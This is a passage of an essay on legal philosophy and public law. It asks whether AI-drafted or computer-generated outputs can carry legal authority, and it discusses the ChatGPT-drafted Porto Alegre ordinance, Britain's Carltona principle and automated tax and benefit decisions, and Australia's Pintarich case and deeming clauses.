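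The council passed the bill in October. The vote was unanimous, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), and the South China Morning Post, citing the Washington Post, reported that all 36 members voted for it. Five councillors signed the final wording, *Redação Final* (2023), between 20 and 26 October. The mayor, Sebastião Melo, signed the same text into law on 23 November as *Lei Complementar nº 993, de 23 de novembro de 2023* (2023). Six days later, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had drafted it.

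To Vima reported that he had deliberately chosen a boring subject because he expected the bill to pass easily. He also said that the council would never have voted on it if he had disclosed its origin. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called the episode a "dangerous precedent", as Singh reported in *This Brazilian city passes its first-ever law drafted by AI chatbot ChatGPT* (2023).

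The ordinance seems to have kept its legal force after the disclosure, as no repeal or annulment appears to have followed. *LC 1002*, a later law amending the same 1987 statute, does not list the new article among those it changes. The city authorised itself to contract out its sanitation services in *Lei nº 14.370, de 21 de novembro de 2025* (2025), and the only repeal mentioned in that law's title is of a paragraph in a different statute.

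On these facts, the ordinance meets all four premises fairly comfortably. The legal office and the committee both confirmed that water supply is a matter for the city, which gives the council legal authority, though not necessarily moral authority. A councillor introduced the bill, as the rules allowed, and neither opinion depended on who had typed it. The council adopted the text as its own by voting for it. The water department now has to replace a stolen meter within 30 days, and it can't excuse a delay on the grounds that a chatbot chose the limit. If 30 days proves unworkable, residents and the department know to ask the council for a different limit.

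Rosário kept ChatGPT's role secret, and if he was right that the bill would otherwise never have come to a vote, his colleagues passed something they would have rejected if they had known more. But they had the text in front of them and voted on what it required. The council would still have enacted the bill if he had secretly copied it from another city. A better complaint is that his colleagues may have examined the bill less closely than they should have. A councillor who sees a 30-day deadline will tend to assume that the sponsor, or someone advising him, has asked whether the department can meet it, but perhaps nobody had asked here. This is a serious problem on Kirby's reading of Raz, which requires an authority to have tried to weigh its subjects' reasons, though it doesn't show that the council failed to enact the text.

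### Whether a law needs someone who meant it

In *The Death of the Legal Author*, the legal philosophers Julieta Rabanos and Bojan Spaić use the ordinance to challenge a common view of legislation. On that view, a statute is an artefact, something a person or body makes on purpose, so there can be no statute without an intention to make one. They argue that ChatGPT has no intentions. If so, defenders of the view have to either deny that ChatGPT's texts can be law or find a human whose intentions can count as the ones behind them. This is another objection to premise 3, because an institution can hardly make a directive its own if nobody meant to direct anyone.

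Whether AI systems have intentions is more debatable for agents that carry out long plans than for a chatbot answering one prompt. The adoption model doesn't require an answer, because it doesn't depend on the drafter's state of mind.

The paper distinguishes three intentions that a lawmaker might have. A type intention is an intention to make a certain kind of thing, such as a rulebook. A token intention is an intention to make a particular one with particular content, such as a rulebook for a student canteen. A causal intention is an intention to change how people behave. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a law teacher who writes a model statute for a class intends to produce that text but doesn't intend to make law or to change anyone's conduct.

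According to the paper, whoever writes the prompt has a type intention and a causal intention. Rosário wanted a law, and he wanted the charges to stop. But ChatGPT generated the wording, so Rabanos and Spaić find no token intention behind it. They conclude that nobody can interpret such a law by asking what its author meant by the words.

When a thief takes a meter from an unlocked box, the department may charge the user only if it proves negligence through a lack of "adequate security measures". ChatGPT supplied that phrase, the drafting staff kept it, and quite possibly no councillor considered whether it required a lock. A court would have to decide that from the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the ordinance. Courts often do the same with statutes that people drafted, since legislators can't foresee every case. If the councillors never considered locks, the ordinance is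 harder to interpret, but it is still the council's.

Rabanos and Spaić argue that law doesn't need a human intention behind it, so they don't look for one to attribute to the machine. They draw partly on the Swedish legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who described laws as "independent imperatives". On his account, an ordinary command requires one person to express a wish to another, but a statute has no such speaker. It influences people because officials followed certain formalities and labelled a form of words "law". Rabanos and Spaić also argue that a community's use of a text can make it law whatever its maker intended, much as an object can acquire a function its designer never intended.

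Rabanos and Spaić end with a thought experiment. A tribe with no formal rules finds a book of instructions, understands it, and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chief uses it to settle disputes, and children learn from it how to behave. Then a member of the tribe discovers a thousand cats walking on a thousand typewriters, and a person who copies out whatever happens to make sense and binds it into books. He runs home shouting that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is mistaken, because the book functions as law and the tribe recognises it as law.

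He is probably mistaken, but the story doesn't show that law needs no intention. Although the cats meant nothing by the book, the tribe met and decided to adopt it, and those present intended to bind themselves to it.

Barbara Levenbook makes a related criticism in *Another Nail in the Coffin of Intentionalism* (2026), a largely favourable review for the legal website Jotwell. She points out that drafting a bill is different from enacting it. Human drafters don't intend to make law either, though they usually intend to convey the wishes of whoever instructed them. Rabanos and Spaić ask whether a chatbot can borrow intentions from the person who prompts it, but not whether the chatbot's text can get intentions from the legislators who pass it.

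Their own sources suggest that it can. The Italian legal philosopher Francesca Poggi, whom they discuss, doubts that a legislature as a whole ever intends to communicate one particular meaning. She rejects adding up the members' intentions, partly because the law attributes a statute to the entire legislature and not just to those who voted for it. But she accepts that legislators share an intention to take part in a procedure and to treat its result as law. Porto Alegre's councillors had that intention. They also had a finished text before them, so they intended at least to enact those words, which is all premise 3 requires.

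Levenbook thinks the ordinance causes more trouble for theorists who rely on the drafter's intentions to explain what a bill means while legislators are still voting on it. That seems right, but the problem is about what bills mean, not who has the authority to pass them.

Even if law needed no intention, Rabanos and Spaić could establish only that AI outputs can count as law, because they expressly leave aside whether those outputs should. Olivecrona's theory explains how a text with the right label gets people to comply, but not why anyone ought to.

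### Adopting texts in advance

Suppose Porto Alegre's council had instead resolved in January that any rule ChatGPT produced about water meters that year would be law. In March, ChatGPT produces a rule requiring residents to keep their meters indoors. The councillors voted on a subject within their powers and intended to make law. In Rabanos and Spaić's terms, they had a type intention but no token intention, since the rule did not exist when they voted. It is hard to believe they made this rule their own. They seem to have delegated their power to ChatGPT while calling it adoption, and ChatGPT can't do what a delegate has to do.

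This objection again concerns premise 3, but it can also apply to premise 2. If the law requires councillors to vote on each by-law, then a single vote in January was not a permissible means of making the rule that appeared in March.

Some advance commitments are reasonable. A by-law can require builders to follow an engineering standard as engineers revise it, and a council can install an electronic sign that sets a speed limit between 20 and 55. The council has already chosen the sign's road, range and purpose, so the number displayed adds little to its decision. With the meters, the council chose only the subject. An institution has a stronger claim to an output it hasn't seen when it has settled more of the question beforehand and is more able to notice and withdraw a bad output.

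In the review, Levenbook recalls an intermediate case that the philosopher Richard Wollheim imagined more than half a century ago. Legislators feed their individual choices on various issues into a machine, which generates a piece of legislation. Perhaps none of them wanted that exact combination, but the result depends on what each of them chose, so they have settled much more of it than a council that types one sentence into a chatbot.

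A signature on every output would not necessarily solve the problem. An official who approves 500 letters an hour has about seven seconds for each. Her approvals are still authorised acts, just as legislators' votes are when they haven't read the bill. But a legislator can usually rely on colleagues and staff who have read it. In Porto Alegre, the drafting staff rewrote the text, and the legal office and a committee examined it, so a councillor who never opened the file could rely on them. If the official is the only person who sees the letters, she has no other reader to rely on.

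### Who is exercising the power

Lazar's requirement that the right people exercise an institution's power can rule out an output even when the institution has enough authority. Suppose a statute gives a benefits officer the power to stop a claimant's payments, and the office installs a system that stops them automatically. Lazar's rough test for power in *Automatic Authorities* is that one agent very probably has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could have done otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control.

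If the officer sets the criteria, watches the results and can stop the system before it does harm, she controls it effectively and exercises her power through it. If the system stops thousands of payments overnight on grounds it has learned, and she finds out in the morning, Lazar's test suggests that the system exercised the power, which the statute did not give it. In that case the objection is to premise 2, because the office has used a means that takes the decision away from the person who was supposed to make it.

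Claimants usually can't tell which of these has happened, because the letter looks the same in both cases and may carry the same officer's name. The office can't answer to a claimant for a decision that it conceals or can't reconstruct, so this lack of publicity undermines premise 4. Publishing the criteria would not be enough if nobody recorded whether the officer had applied them.

Porto Alegre's secrecy was less damaging. Rosário hid how the ordinance was drafted, but its text and the mayor's signature were public, so any resident could find out which bodies had exercised the power and check whether they were entitled to. Finegold, the Massachusetts senator, supported using ChatGPT to write bills as long as its use was clear, and he wanted its work to carry a watermark. A disclosure rule is sensible and might have led Porto Alegre's councillors to ask where the 30 days came from, but a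 legislature can enact a text with authority even when someone has broken that rule.

### Ten thousand benefit claims

The four premises don't require an output to be accurate, but an invented example shows why accuracy still matters and what it can't do. A benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. Its staff get 6% (600 claims) wrong, while an AI system would get 2% (200 claims) wrong. Switching to the system would give 400 more people a year the right decision.

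These figures bear directly on Raz's normal justification thesis, but they compare the system with the staff, while his test compares the decision with the claimants' own judgement. The claimants' reasons include claiming what the rules allow and leaving the rest of the fund for others. Suppose that claimants who worked out their own entitlements would get 1,500 cases (15%) wrong. The staff and the system would then both pass the test, the system more easily.

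Although the system is right 98% of the time overall, it may still fail a particular group. Suppose that all 200 of its errors fall on 400 claimants whose earnings change from week to week, so that half of them get a wrong decision. At their usual error rates, the staff would get 24 of these cases wrong and the claimants themselves would get 60 wrong. These claimants would do much better to trust their own arithmetic than the system, so on Raz's test it has no authority over them on this question.

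Now suppose that a charity buys the same system, runs it on the same 10,000 files and sends out letters telling people how much benefit to repay. Its letters are as accurate as the office's would be. A claimant might reasonably treat one as a forecast of what the office will decide, but the charity can't oblige anyone to repay or penalise people who ignore its letters. The office could already demand repayment when its staff were getting 600 claims wrong. Accuracy can't explain this difference, because the charity makes fewer errors than the office's staff did.

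Raz can agree about the charity. Following its letters would not help claimants much, since the office decides what they are paid and makes the payments. He can also accept that the system's accuracy strengthens the office's authority, because claimants do better under an office that makes fewer mistakes. For Darwall, accuracy could at most help show that claimants can reasonably accept an authority whose standing comes from somewhere else. On both accounts, the standing comes from the office, even if the machine is what makes its decisions reliable.

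The office therefore can't substitute the 2% figure for a missing premise. If the statute allows only an officer to decide claims, and no officer has adopted the system's answers, those answers are not legally binding. The staff's decisions generally are, even though they contain three times as many errors.

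## Britain: the minister's officials and the officer's computer

British statutes usually give a power to a named office-holder, often a Secretary of State, the minister who heads a department. Someone given a power generally may not pass it on unless the law allows it. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives two reasons for this rule in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. An office-holder who hands over a decision has not made it, and may also escape responsibility for it. Office-holders may take advice, but Sales cites a Home Secretary who went too far by acting as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others.

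If the courts applied this rule strictly, government would stop, because ministers hold far more powers than they could exercise in person.

### The requisitioned factory

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory from a company called Carltona. Wartime regulations gave this power to the Commissioners of Works, headed by a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision. The company argued that a commissioner should have made it personally, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943).

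In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quotes Lord Greene's reasons. He said that no minister could attend to each of the thousands of requisitions, and that these functions were "constitutionally properly given to ministers because they are constitutionally responsible". Ministers would be expected to give important work to experienced officials, he said, and if they didn't, Parliament was the place to complain.

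Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, stresses that the minister delegates nothing under the Carltona principle, because the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" and the decision is legally the minister's own. Carltona is therefore a rule of attribution, so it does not breach the ban on passing on powers.

The minister's workload explains why someone else has to decide, but not why that person's decision should count as the minister's. A trade association could also have saved the minister time by choosing which factories to take. The difference is that the minister answers for the official. In a later case, Lord Griffiths described the person who may act for a minister as a member of the department "for whom he accepts responsibility". In January 1943, an MP demanded the name of an official whom he called a wrongdoer. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, replied in the Commons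 that the minister is responsible to Parliament and should take responsibility if his officers do wrong (Hansard, 1943).

The argument for derived authority requires an institution to make an output its own (premise 3) and to answer for it (premise 4). Carltona links the two, since an official's decision belongs to the minister partly because the minister will answer for it. But the minister answers to Parliament, while premise 4 requires the institution to answer to the people it addresses. Carltona's owners could sue or ask an MP to raise the matter, but the principle itself gave them no right to an explanation.

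An accountable decision-maker is not always enough either. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation allowed detention where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted both times of attempting to escape from lawful custody. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions. Lord Kerr pointed out that the legislation dealt with making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs, and allowed junior ministers only to sign. He also relied on the gravity of detention without trial and on the example of a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, who had managed to consider every order himself.

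The junior minister answered to Parliament too. In an earlier case about how long life prisoners must serve, the courts let junior ministers decide, partly because they answered to Parliament and partly because there were 274 such cases in 1990 alone. That accountability made no difference in Adams's case, because Parliament had wanted one particular person's judgement. Without that judgement the order had no legal force, so the custody was unlawful and trying to escape was not an offence.

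### What section 2 says about computers

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, expressly lets a computer make any "decision, determination or assessment falling to be made" by the Secretary of State under a list of benefit and child support statutes. The power stays with the Secretary of State, so a computer can't do anything under the section that the minister could not have done. But the section is not limited to arithmetic, and it makes no exception for decisions that involve discretion.

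Section 2 allows these decisions to be made by an officer acting under the minister's authority "but also" by a computer. The part about officers restates Carltona. If Carltona had already covered computers, the part about computers would have been unnecessary, although Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. The wording also treats the computer as an alternative to the officer rather than a tool she uses. Section 2 expressly allows the computer to make the decision, whereas Australian deeming clauses treat a computer's decision as that of a named office-holder.

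The computer must be one "for whose operation such an officer is responsible", meaning an officer acting under the minister's authority. If no such officer is responsible for a computer's operation, this part of the section does not authorise its decisions. Responsibility, which Lord Greene gave as a reason for attributing decisions to ministers, is now a statutory condition.

The section also covers computers run by contractors, but the contractor must be responsible for the computer's operation. This applies only to decisions the contractor could already make, so a firm allowed to assess claims can automate its assessments but can't use a computer to take over decisions reserved to officials. In English law a "person" can be a company, so the responsible person may be a firm rather than an individual in it. The firm may be running a model that it bought and can't alter, in which case responsibility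 under section 2 could rest with a company that can't correct the model's faults. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems.

Parliament later changed the list of statutes, but an amended version of *Use of computers* from 2013 keeps the same words about responsibility.

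### What the officer answers for

The section makes the officer responsible for the computer's "operation" and does not mention its individual decisions. If a benefits computer counts the same month's wages twice for 3,000 people whose employers paid them early, the officer has to answer for it, because someone should have tested for early payment, noticed the drop in benefits and stopped the run. If the computer works properly but an employer reports the wrong wage, the claimant still gets a wrong decision, though the officer may have nothing to answer for.

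The section is probably best read as making the officer answer for the system and the department answer for each outcome. The decision was the Secretary of State's to make, and the claimant can ask the department to reconsider it or appeal to a tribunal. If the officer had to answer for each outcome as though she had decided it herself, she would need to look at every claim, and there would be little point in letting a computer decide.

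Dividing responsibility like this works only if someone can trace a wrong outcome to its cause. When a program applies fixed rules, the officer can open the file, see which rule produced the figure and find out whether it affected one claimant or thousands. She may not be able to do this with a system that has learned patterns from past claims.

*Good decision making*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, suggests that a fully automated process with limited human oversight may lack the responsibility that section 2 requires. The section's wording doesn't quite go that far, as it lets the computer decide without requiring anyone to check the decision first. But being responsible for a computer's operation must involve more than being named on an organisation chart. If the officer can't test the system, investigate its errors or switch it off, it is hard to see what Parliament or a claimant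 could usefully hold her responsible for.

### Tax notices with no officer behind them

For years tax law had no equivalent of section 2. When Khan Properties filed a company tax return about six weeks late, HMRC, the British tax authority, issued a penalty. According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the notice contained the words "I attach" but named no officer. The statute allowed an authorised officer to set a penalty at the amount that was right "in his opinion". *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* explains that the tribunal held this required a flesh-and-blood human being. Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* adds that the tribunal found nothing in the tax statute comparable to section 2.

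In *Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs v Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal was more lenient about notices telling people to file a return. It held that an officer had to have authorised the notice, but no identified officer had to issue it. The two rulings are compatible. An officer can decide in advance that everyone on a list will get a standard notice, and a computer that sends the notices is then carrying out her decision. It is harder for her to form an opinion about the right penalty for a taxpayer she has never considered.

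Peter Marano, whose penalties for filing late included one of £574,422, challenged HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), HMRC produced little more than microfiche records and a screenshot. The first tribunal inferred that officers must have authorised the program, because it thought it incredible that someone had hacked the computer or that an artificial intelligence had been choosing its own parameters in 2013. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation, because there was no evidence about who had set the criteria or even whose computers had sent the notices.

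Marano lost anyway, because Parliament had changed the law in 2020. Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* (2020) allows HMRC to do anything an officer may do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". With some exceptions, the law treats the section as always having been in force. Tax Journal's *Other cases that caught our eye* (2024) reported that the Court of Appeal dismissed Marano's appeal. HMRC therefore no longer has to prove that an officer was involved.

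Section 103 gives HMRC the authority to issue such notices but, unlike section 2, does not require any particular person to be responsible for the computer. HMRC still has to answer for the notices, since taxpayers can appeal. In Marano's case this may have been enough, because the statute fixed the penalty as a percentage of the unpaid tax and there was little for an official to explain. It would be less satisfactory if the amount depended on someone's judgement. The Court of Appeal expressly left open whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement.

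### Could a computer be the minister's alter ego?

Where a statute has no such clause, a department might argue that Carltona already covers its computer. The minister can answer to Parliament for a computer just as for an official, and the argument from workload is even stronger with millions of decisions. Morrison's refusal to name his official also suggests that the public need not be able to hold the actual decision-maker to account if the minister takes responsibility. If so, it might not matter that a computer can't answer for itself.

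Sales says it "cannot be assumed" that authority that extends to a minister's officials also extends to an automated system, or that permission to delegate to a person covers delegation to a machine. Legislators often did not have automation in mind. The judges' words also fit people better than machines, since Lord Greene spoke of "responsible officials" and Lord Griffiths of a member of the department.

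A minister can give difficult cases to a senior official, ask her why she decided as she did, and discipline her if she was careless. A department can test a computer and replace it, but can't discipline it. Sales accepts that a well-built system can leave a good audit trail, but that trail may not explain a learned model's output. In the case about life prisoners, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". Sales wants courts to examine carefully any reasons given after the event, especially when the official accountable for a system can't explain its decision.

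Morrison could keep his official's name from the Commons and still learn from him what had happened. If neither the minister nor anyone in the department can discover why a system refused a claim, the minister can apologise and pay compensation but can't account for the refusal. The minister is then much like the ladder company, liable but with no authority over anyone. So Carltona would extend most naturally to programs that apply rules officials have chosen and can explain. But it is least necessary for those programs, because an official has already made the decision that the computer carries out.

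Even if Carltona did cover computers, another rule would limit their use. Someone who holds a discretionary power must be willing to consider each case on its merits and depart from a policy where necessary. Sales thinks it may therefore be unlawful to automate such a power without oversight by the person who holds it. He doubts that AI is suited, at least for now, to deciding whether someone is "of good character". A department could still use a system to flag cases for an official. The official would need the authority and competence to change the result, and would have to consider all the relevant data.

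The courts have not settled the matter. *Administrative law and the machines of government* (Cobbe, 2019) found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to automated decisions. In its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, still listed as "unanswered" the question of whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.

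### The rules since February 2026

Data protection law now gives people some rights against automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, rewrote the rules on these decisions in the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law had generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions, and now permits them with safeguards.

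The safeguards apply to decisions that use personal data, have a legal or similarly significant effect, and involve "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Unless the person has explicitly consented, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. A computer's decision on a disability benefit claim would probably have to meet these conditions, and section 2 of the 1998 Act could help show that the law authorised it.

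These rights provide much of what Carltona leaves out, because they make the organisation answer to the person affected as well as to Parliament. But they concern premise 4, while the dispute over Carltona is about premises 2 and 3. If a statute requires an officer to decide, a department doesn't meet that requirement by letting people contest the computer's decision.

The safeguards also stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. The official who approves 500 letters an hour presumably would not count as meaningfully involved, though the Act lets ministers specify by regulation what does. For officials who are meaningfully involved, Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks to an older duty to inform themselves adequately. In the Tameside case of the 1970s, the Education Secretary ordered a council to go ahead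 with a plan to replace its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time for the new school year. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with the selection, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them. The House of Lords held that he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should similarly inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The official's signature would then mean more, because the official would need grounds for trusting the system as well as the power to overrule it. But the duty is not very demanding, since courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because a system's reliability may be central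 to whether the decision was rational.

More general reform is some way off. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists public-sector automated decision-making among the projects under way in April 2026, but no proposals appear to have followed. A related project on how departments review their own decisions is paused, although these internal reviews settle far more social security claims than tribunals do, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The automation project could lead to a general legal framework, new laws for particular departments, or a guide to good practice. A guide might improve how departments use computers, but it could not authorise a computer to make a decision that Parliament had reserved for an official.

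## Australia: a tax letter nobody decided, and laws that name a decision-maker

In the British tax cases, HMRC struggled to show that an officer was behind the notices its computer issued. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, by contrast, knew which officer was behind the letter he received. They had spoken by telephone a few days earlier, and the officer had the power to grant what Pintarich wanted. The letter appeared to grant it, but the tax office later said that nobody had decided to do so, and the courts agreed.

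### The letter of 8 December 2014

Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late, after a long divorce that had put his assets under a trustee's control. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, made up of about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest.

The Commissioner of Taxation had the power to waive it and had delegated that power to the Deputy Commissioner. The Deputy Commissioner had authorised Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano could therefore waive any amount, but he mistakenly thought his legal power was restricted by an internal policy that set a limit of $75,000 for officers of his rank.

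The two men left their telephone call with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano wrote in his note that the office wanted the tax paid in full while it considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

Celantano keyed some details into one of the office's templates for bulk letters. The system composed the letter and sent it from another location, and he didn't read it first. The letter, issued under the Deputy Commissioner's name, said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The figure was only about $17,000 more than the tax, so the letter appeared to waive roughly $318,000 of interest. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest got into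 the letter.

Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid on the last day allowed. In the meantime the office had sent him routine statements that still showed the interest building up. In May 2015 it refused to waive the interest, except for a few months when it had been slow to reply, and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. Three months later it told him that it had sent the December letter in error. In May 2016, after another request, it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow.

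Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the office had used its power to waive the interest, and that it could not use the power again to take the waiver back. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument by two to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

### A conclusion and its expression

All three appeal judges read the letter much as Pintarich and his bank had, as an agreement to accept $839,115.43 in full settlement. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a letter can announce a decision that nobody has made. They said a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion".

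The letter was an outward expression of a conclusion, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano had decided that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay. He had not decided whether to waive the interest, which he thought he had no authority to do, and nobody else in the office had considered it.

The majority took their test from *Semunigus*, a 1999 case about a refugee claim. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The court had to decide whether the member could still reconsider. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the question was whether he had done enough to make his conclusion final. The majority in Pintarich's case acknowledged that the cases differed but saw no reason not to apply the same test to a waiver.

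The majority could have decided the case on a narrower ground. The statute allows the Commissioner to waive this kind of interest only when satisfied of certain things, such as that the taxpayer didn't cause the delay and tried to limit its effects, or that a waiver is otherwise appropriate. There was no sign that Celantano had been satisfied of any of them. This requirement is close to the British rule that a penalty needed an officer's opinion, and a ruling based on it would have had little effect on statutes with different wording. The majority mentioned the point but didn't rely on it.

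Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that officials can make decisions they don't intend, as courts do when an order doesn't match what the judge intended. Such an order is still an order, though courts have a procedure for correcting it. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He also relied on a case about two organisations that wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. When the local council gave one a permit, it also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody there had thought about refusing it.

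Kerr asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Under this test, he said, people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. But waiving interest was part of Celantano's job, and Pintarich had no reason to doubt that the letter resulted from their discussions. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to stand by the letter's payment deadline while disowning its sentence about interest. He added that the bank, whose position none of the parties had mentioned, might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

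The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but they thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, as he expected officials and automated systems to depend on each other more and more.

The ruling didn't settle whether the letter might have bound the office in other ways. At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich also wanted to argue that he had a contract with the office, or that it could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but all three judges refused to let him add these arguments so late, because the office might have brought different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. Kerr thought the arguments had some potential merit.

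In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success. Huggins's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision. She reports that a senator afterwards asked the tax office how people could rely on its letters. Neil Olesen, its second commissioner, agreed that the episode didn't look good and said the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

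### Whose letter was it?

The case seems to count against the view that an accountable institution can lend its authority to what its machines produce. The letter came from the tax office's own system, carried the Deputy Commissioner's name and dealt with a matter within the office's powers. Pintarich could and did take the office to court, but the waiver still had no legal effect.

This does not refute the view, because the argument for derived authority requires more than accountability. The institution must also have made the output its own (premise 3), and the majority found that nobody had done this. The tax office was in much the same position as the ladder company. It had to answer for the letter, and it waived some of the interest because of the trouble the letter had caused, but it had not exercised its power to waive interest when it sent the letter.

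Pintarich wanted the letter to bind the office, whereas the four premises concern outputs that bind the people who receive them. Premise 3 matters in both cases, because a waiver reduces what a taxpayer owes, and a demand creates a duty to pay, only if it is the office's own.

The case suggests that adoption needs an act by someone, but the judges disagreed about what that act must be. The majority thought someone with the power to decide must have reached the conclusion stated in the letter. Kerr thought it was enough that an officer with that power, dealing with the taxpayer's request, sent him something that anyone would take for a decision.

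The majority's version fits poorly with how institutions usually adopt texts, since ministers and councillors often approve things they haven't read. The majority might reply that such people at least mean to approve whatever is in front of them, while Celantano thought he was sending something else. On that reply, the problem is his mistake about what the letter said. But a minister makes the same mistake when she signs a document in which her assistant has mistyped a figure, and her signature normally still counts.

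People also have to be able to tell what an authority's directives are. A taxpayer can read a letter and check that it came from the right office, but can't check what an officer was thinking when filling in a template. If the officer's thinking is what matters, nobody can fully rely on a computer-generated letter without questioning the officer. Kerr's test lets people rely on what they can see, so it is the better account of adoption.

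The majority's test has a drawback, though, because mistaken letters can also go against the person who receives them. Suppose a woman receives a letter, produced from a faulty template, saying that the tax office has refused to give her more time to pay. On Kerr's view there is at least an apparent refusal, which she may have to get a court to set aside. On the majority's view nobody has refused, and her request is still open. This is better for her in principle, but the evidence of what the officer concluded is in the office's files, and she has no reason to ask for it if she believes the letter. The majority's test is therefore most likely to benefit the tax office, which knows what its officers were thinking.

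Others worry that the test will put fully automated decisions beyond the courts. According to AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021), an output with no human involvement is unlikely to count as a "decision" under the main federal statute on judicial review. Agencies might then automate to avoid review. That may be too pessimistic, because the majority were asking whether the office had used a particular power, not whether a court could review an output. They said cases about the review statute gave them little help, and they accepted that their test might not apply to every issue. But an agency resisting a challenge could still quote them.

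### Naming the decision-maker in advance

Parliament can prevent this sort of dispute by specifying in a statute whose decision a computer's output is. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does this for welfare payments. The Department of Social Services' *6.1.7 Steps in the social security review & appeals system* explains that the Secretary, who heads the department, may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the Secretary's own. If a program calculates a pensioner's rate, she can ask for a review just as if the Secretary or a delegate had set it.

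Such provisions are known as deeming clauses. Huggins cites a journalist's July 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions for the responsible officer. In his dissent, Kerr mentioned another, in a 2011 statute on registering business names.

A deeming clause attributes a program's decision to the Secretary by statute, much as Carltona attributes officials' decisions to their minister in Britain. It provides the decision-maker that the majority could not find in Pintarich's case. The decision counts as the Secretary's even if the Secretary has never heard of the pensioner or reached any conclusion about her.

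A deeming clause might not have saved Pintarich's waiver. Clauses like section 6A settle whose decision it is when a program has made one, but they don't turn all computer output into decisions. The tax office's template system filled in a standard letter, and nobody had set it up to work out who deserved relief from interest. A court could reasonably say that the program had not decided the question either.

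They also cannot make an unlawful decision lawful. Suppose a statute reduces a pension by 50 cents for every dollar earned above a threshold, and a programmer enters 60 cents by mistake. A pensioner who earns $200 above the threshold loses $120 instead of $100. The clause treats the deduction as the Secretary's, so the pensioner knows whose decision to challenge and can have it corrected. But the Secretary had no power to take the extra $20, and attributing the program's decision to the Secretary doesn't create that power.

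The clause satisfies two premises of the argument for derived authority: it permits the use of a computer (premise 2) and makes the output the office's own (premise 3). It also helps the office answer to the people affected, which is half of premise 4. It can't satisfy premise 1, because it can't give the office authority that the office didn't already have.

Review is also less useful than it looks when the same mistake affects everyone. In *iDecide*, a speech published by the Federal Court of Australia, Justice Perry warned that undetected programming errors can produce wrong decisions on a wide scale. If the 60-cent error affects 40,000 pensioners, all of them can ask for a review, but only those who check the arithmetic will know to ask.

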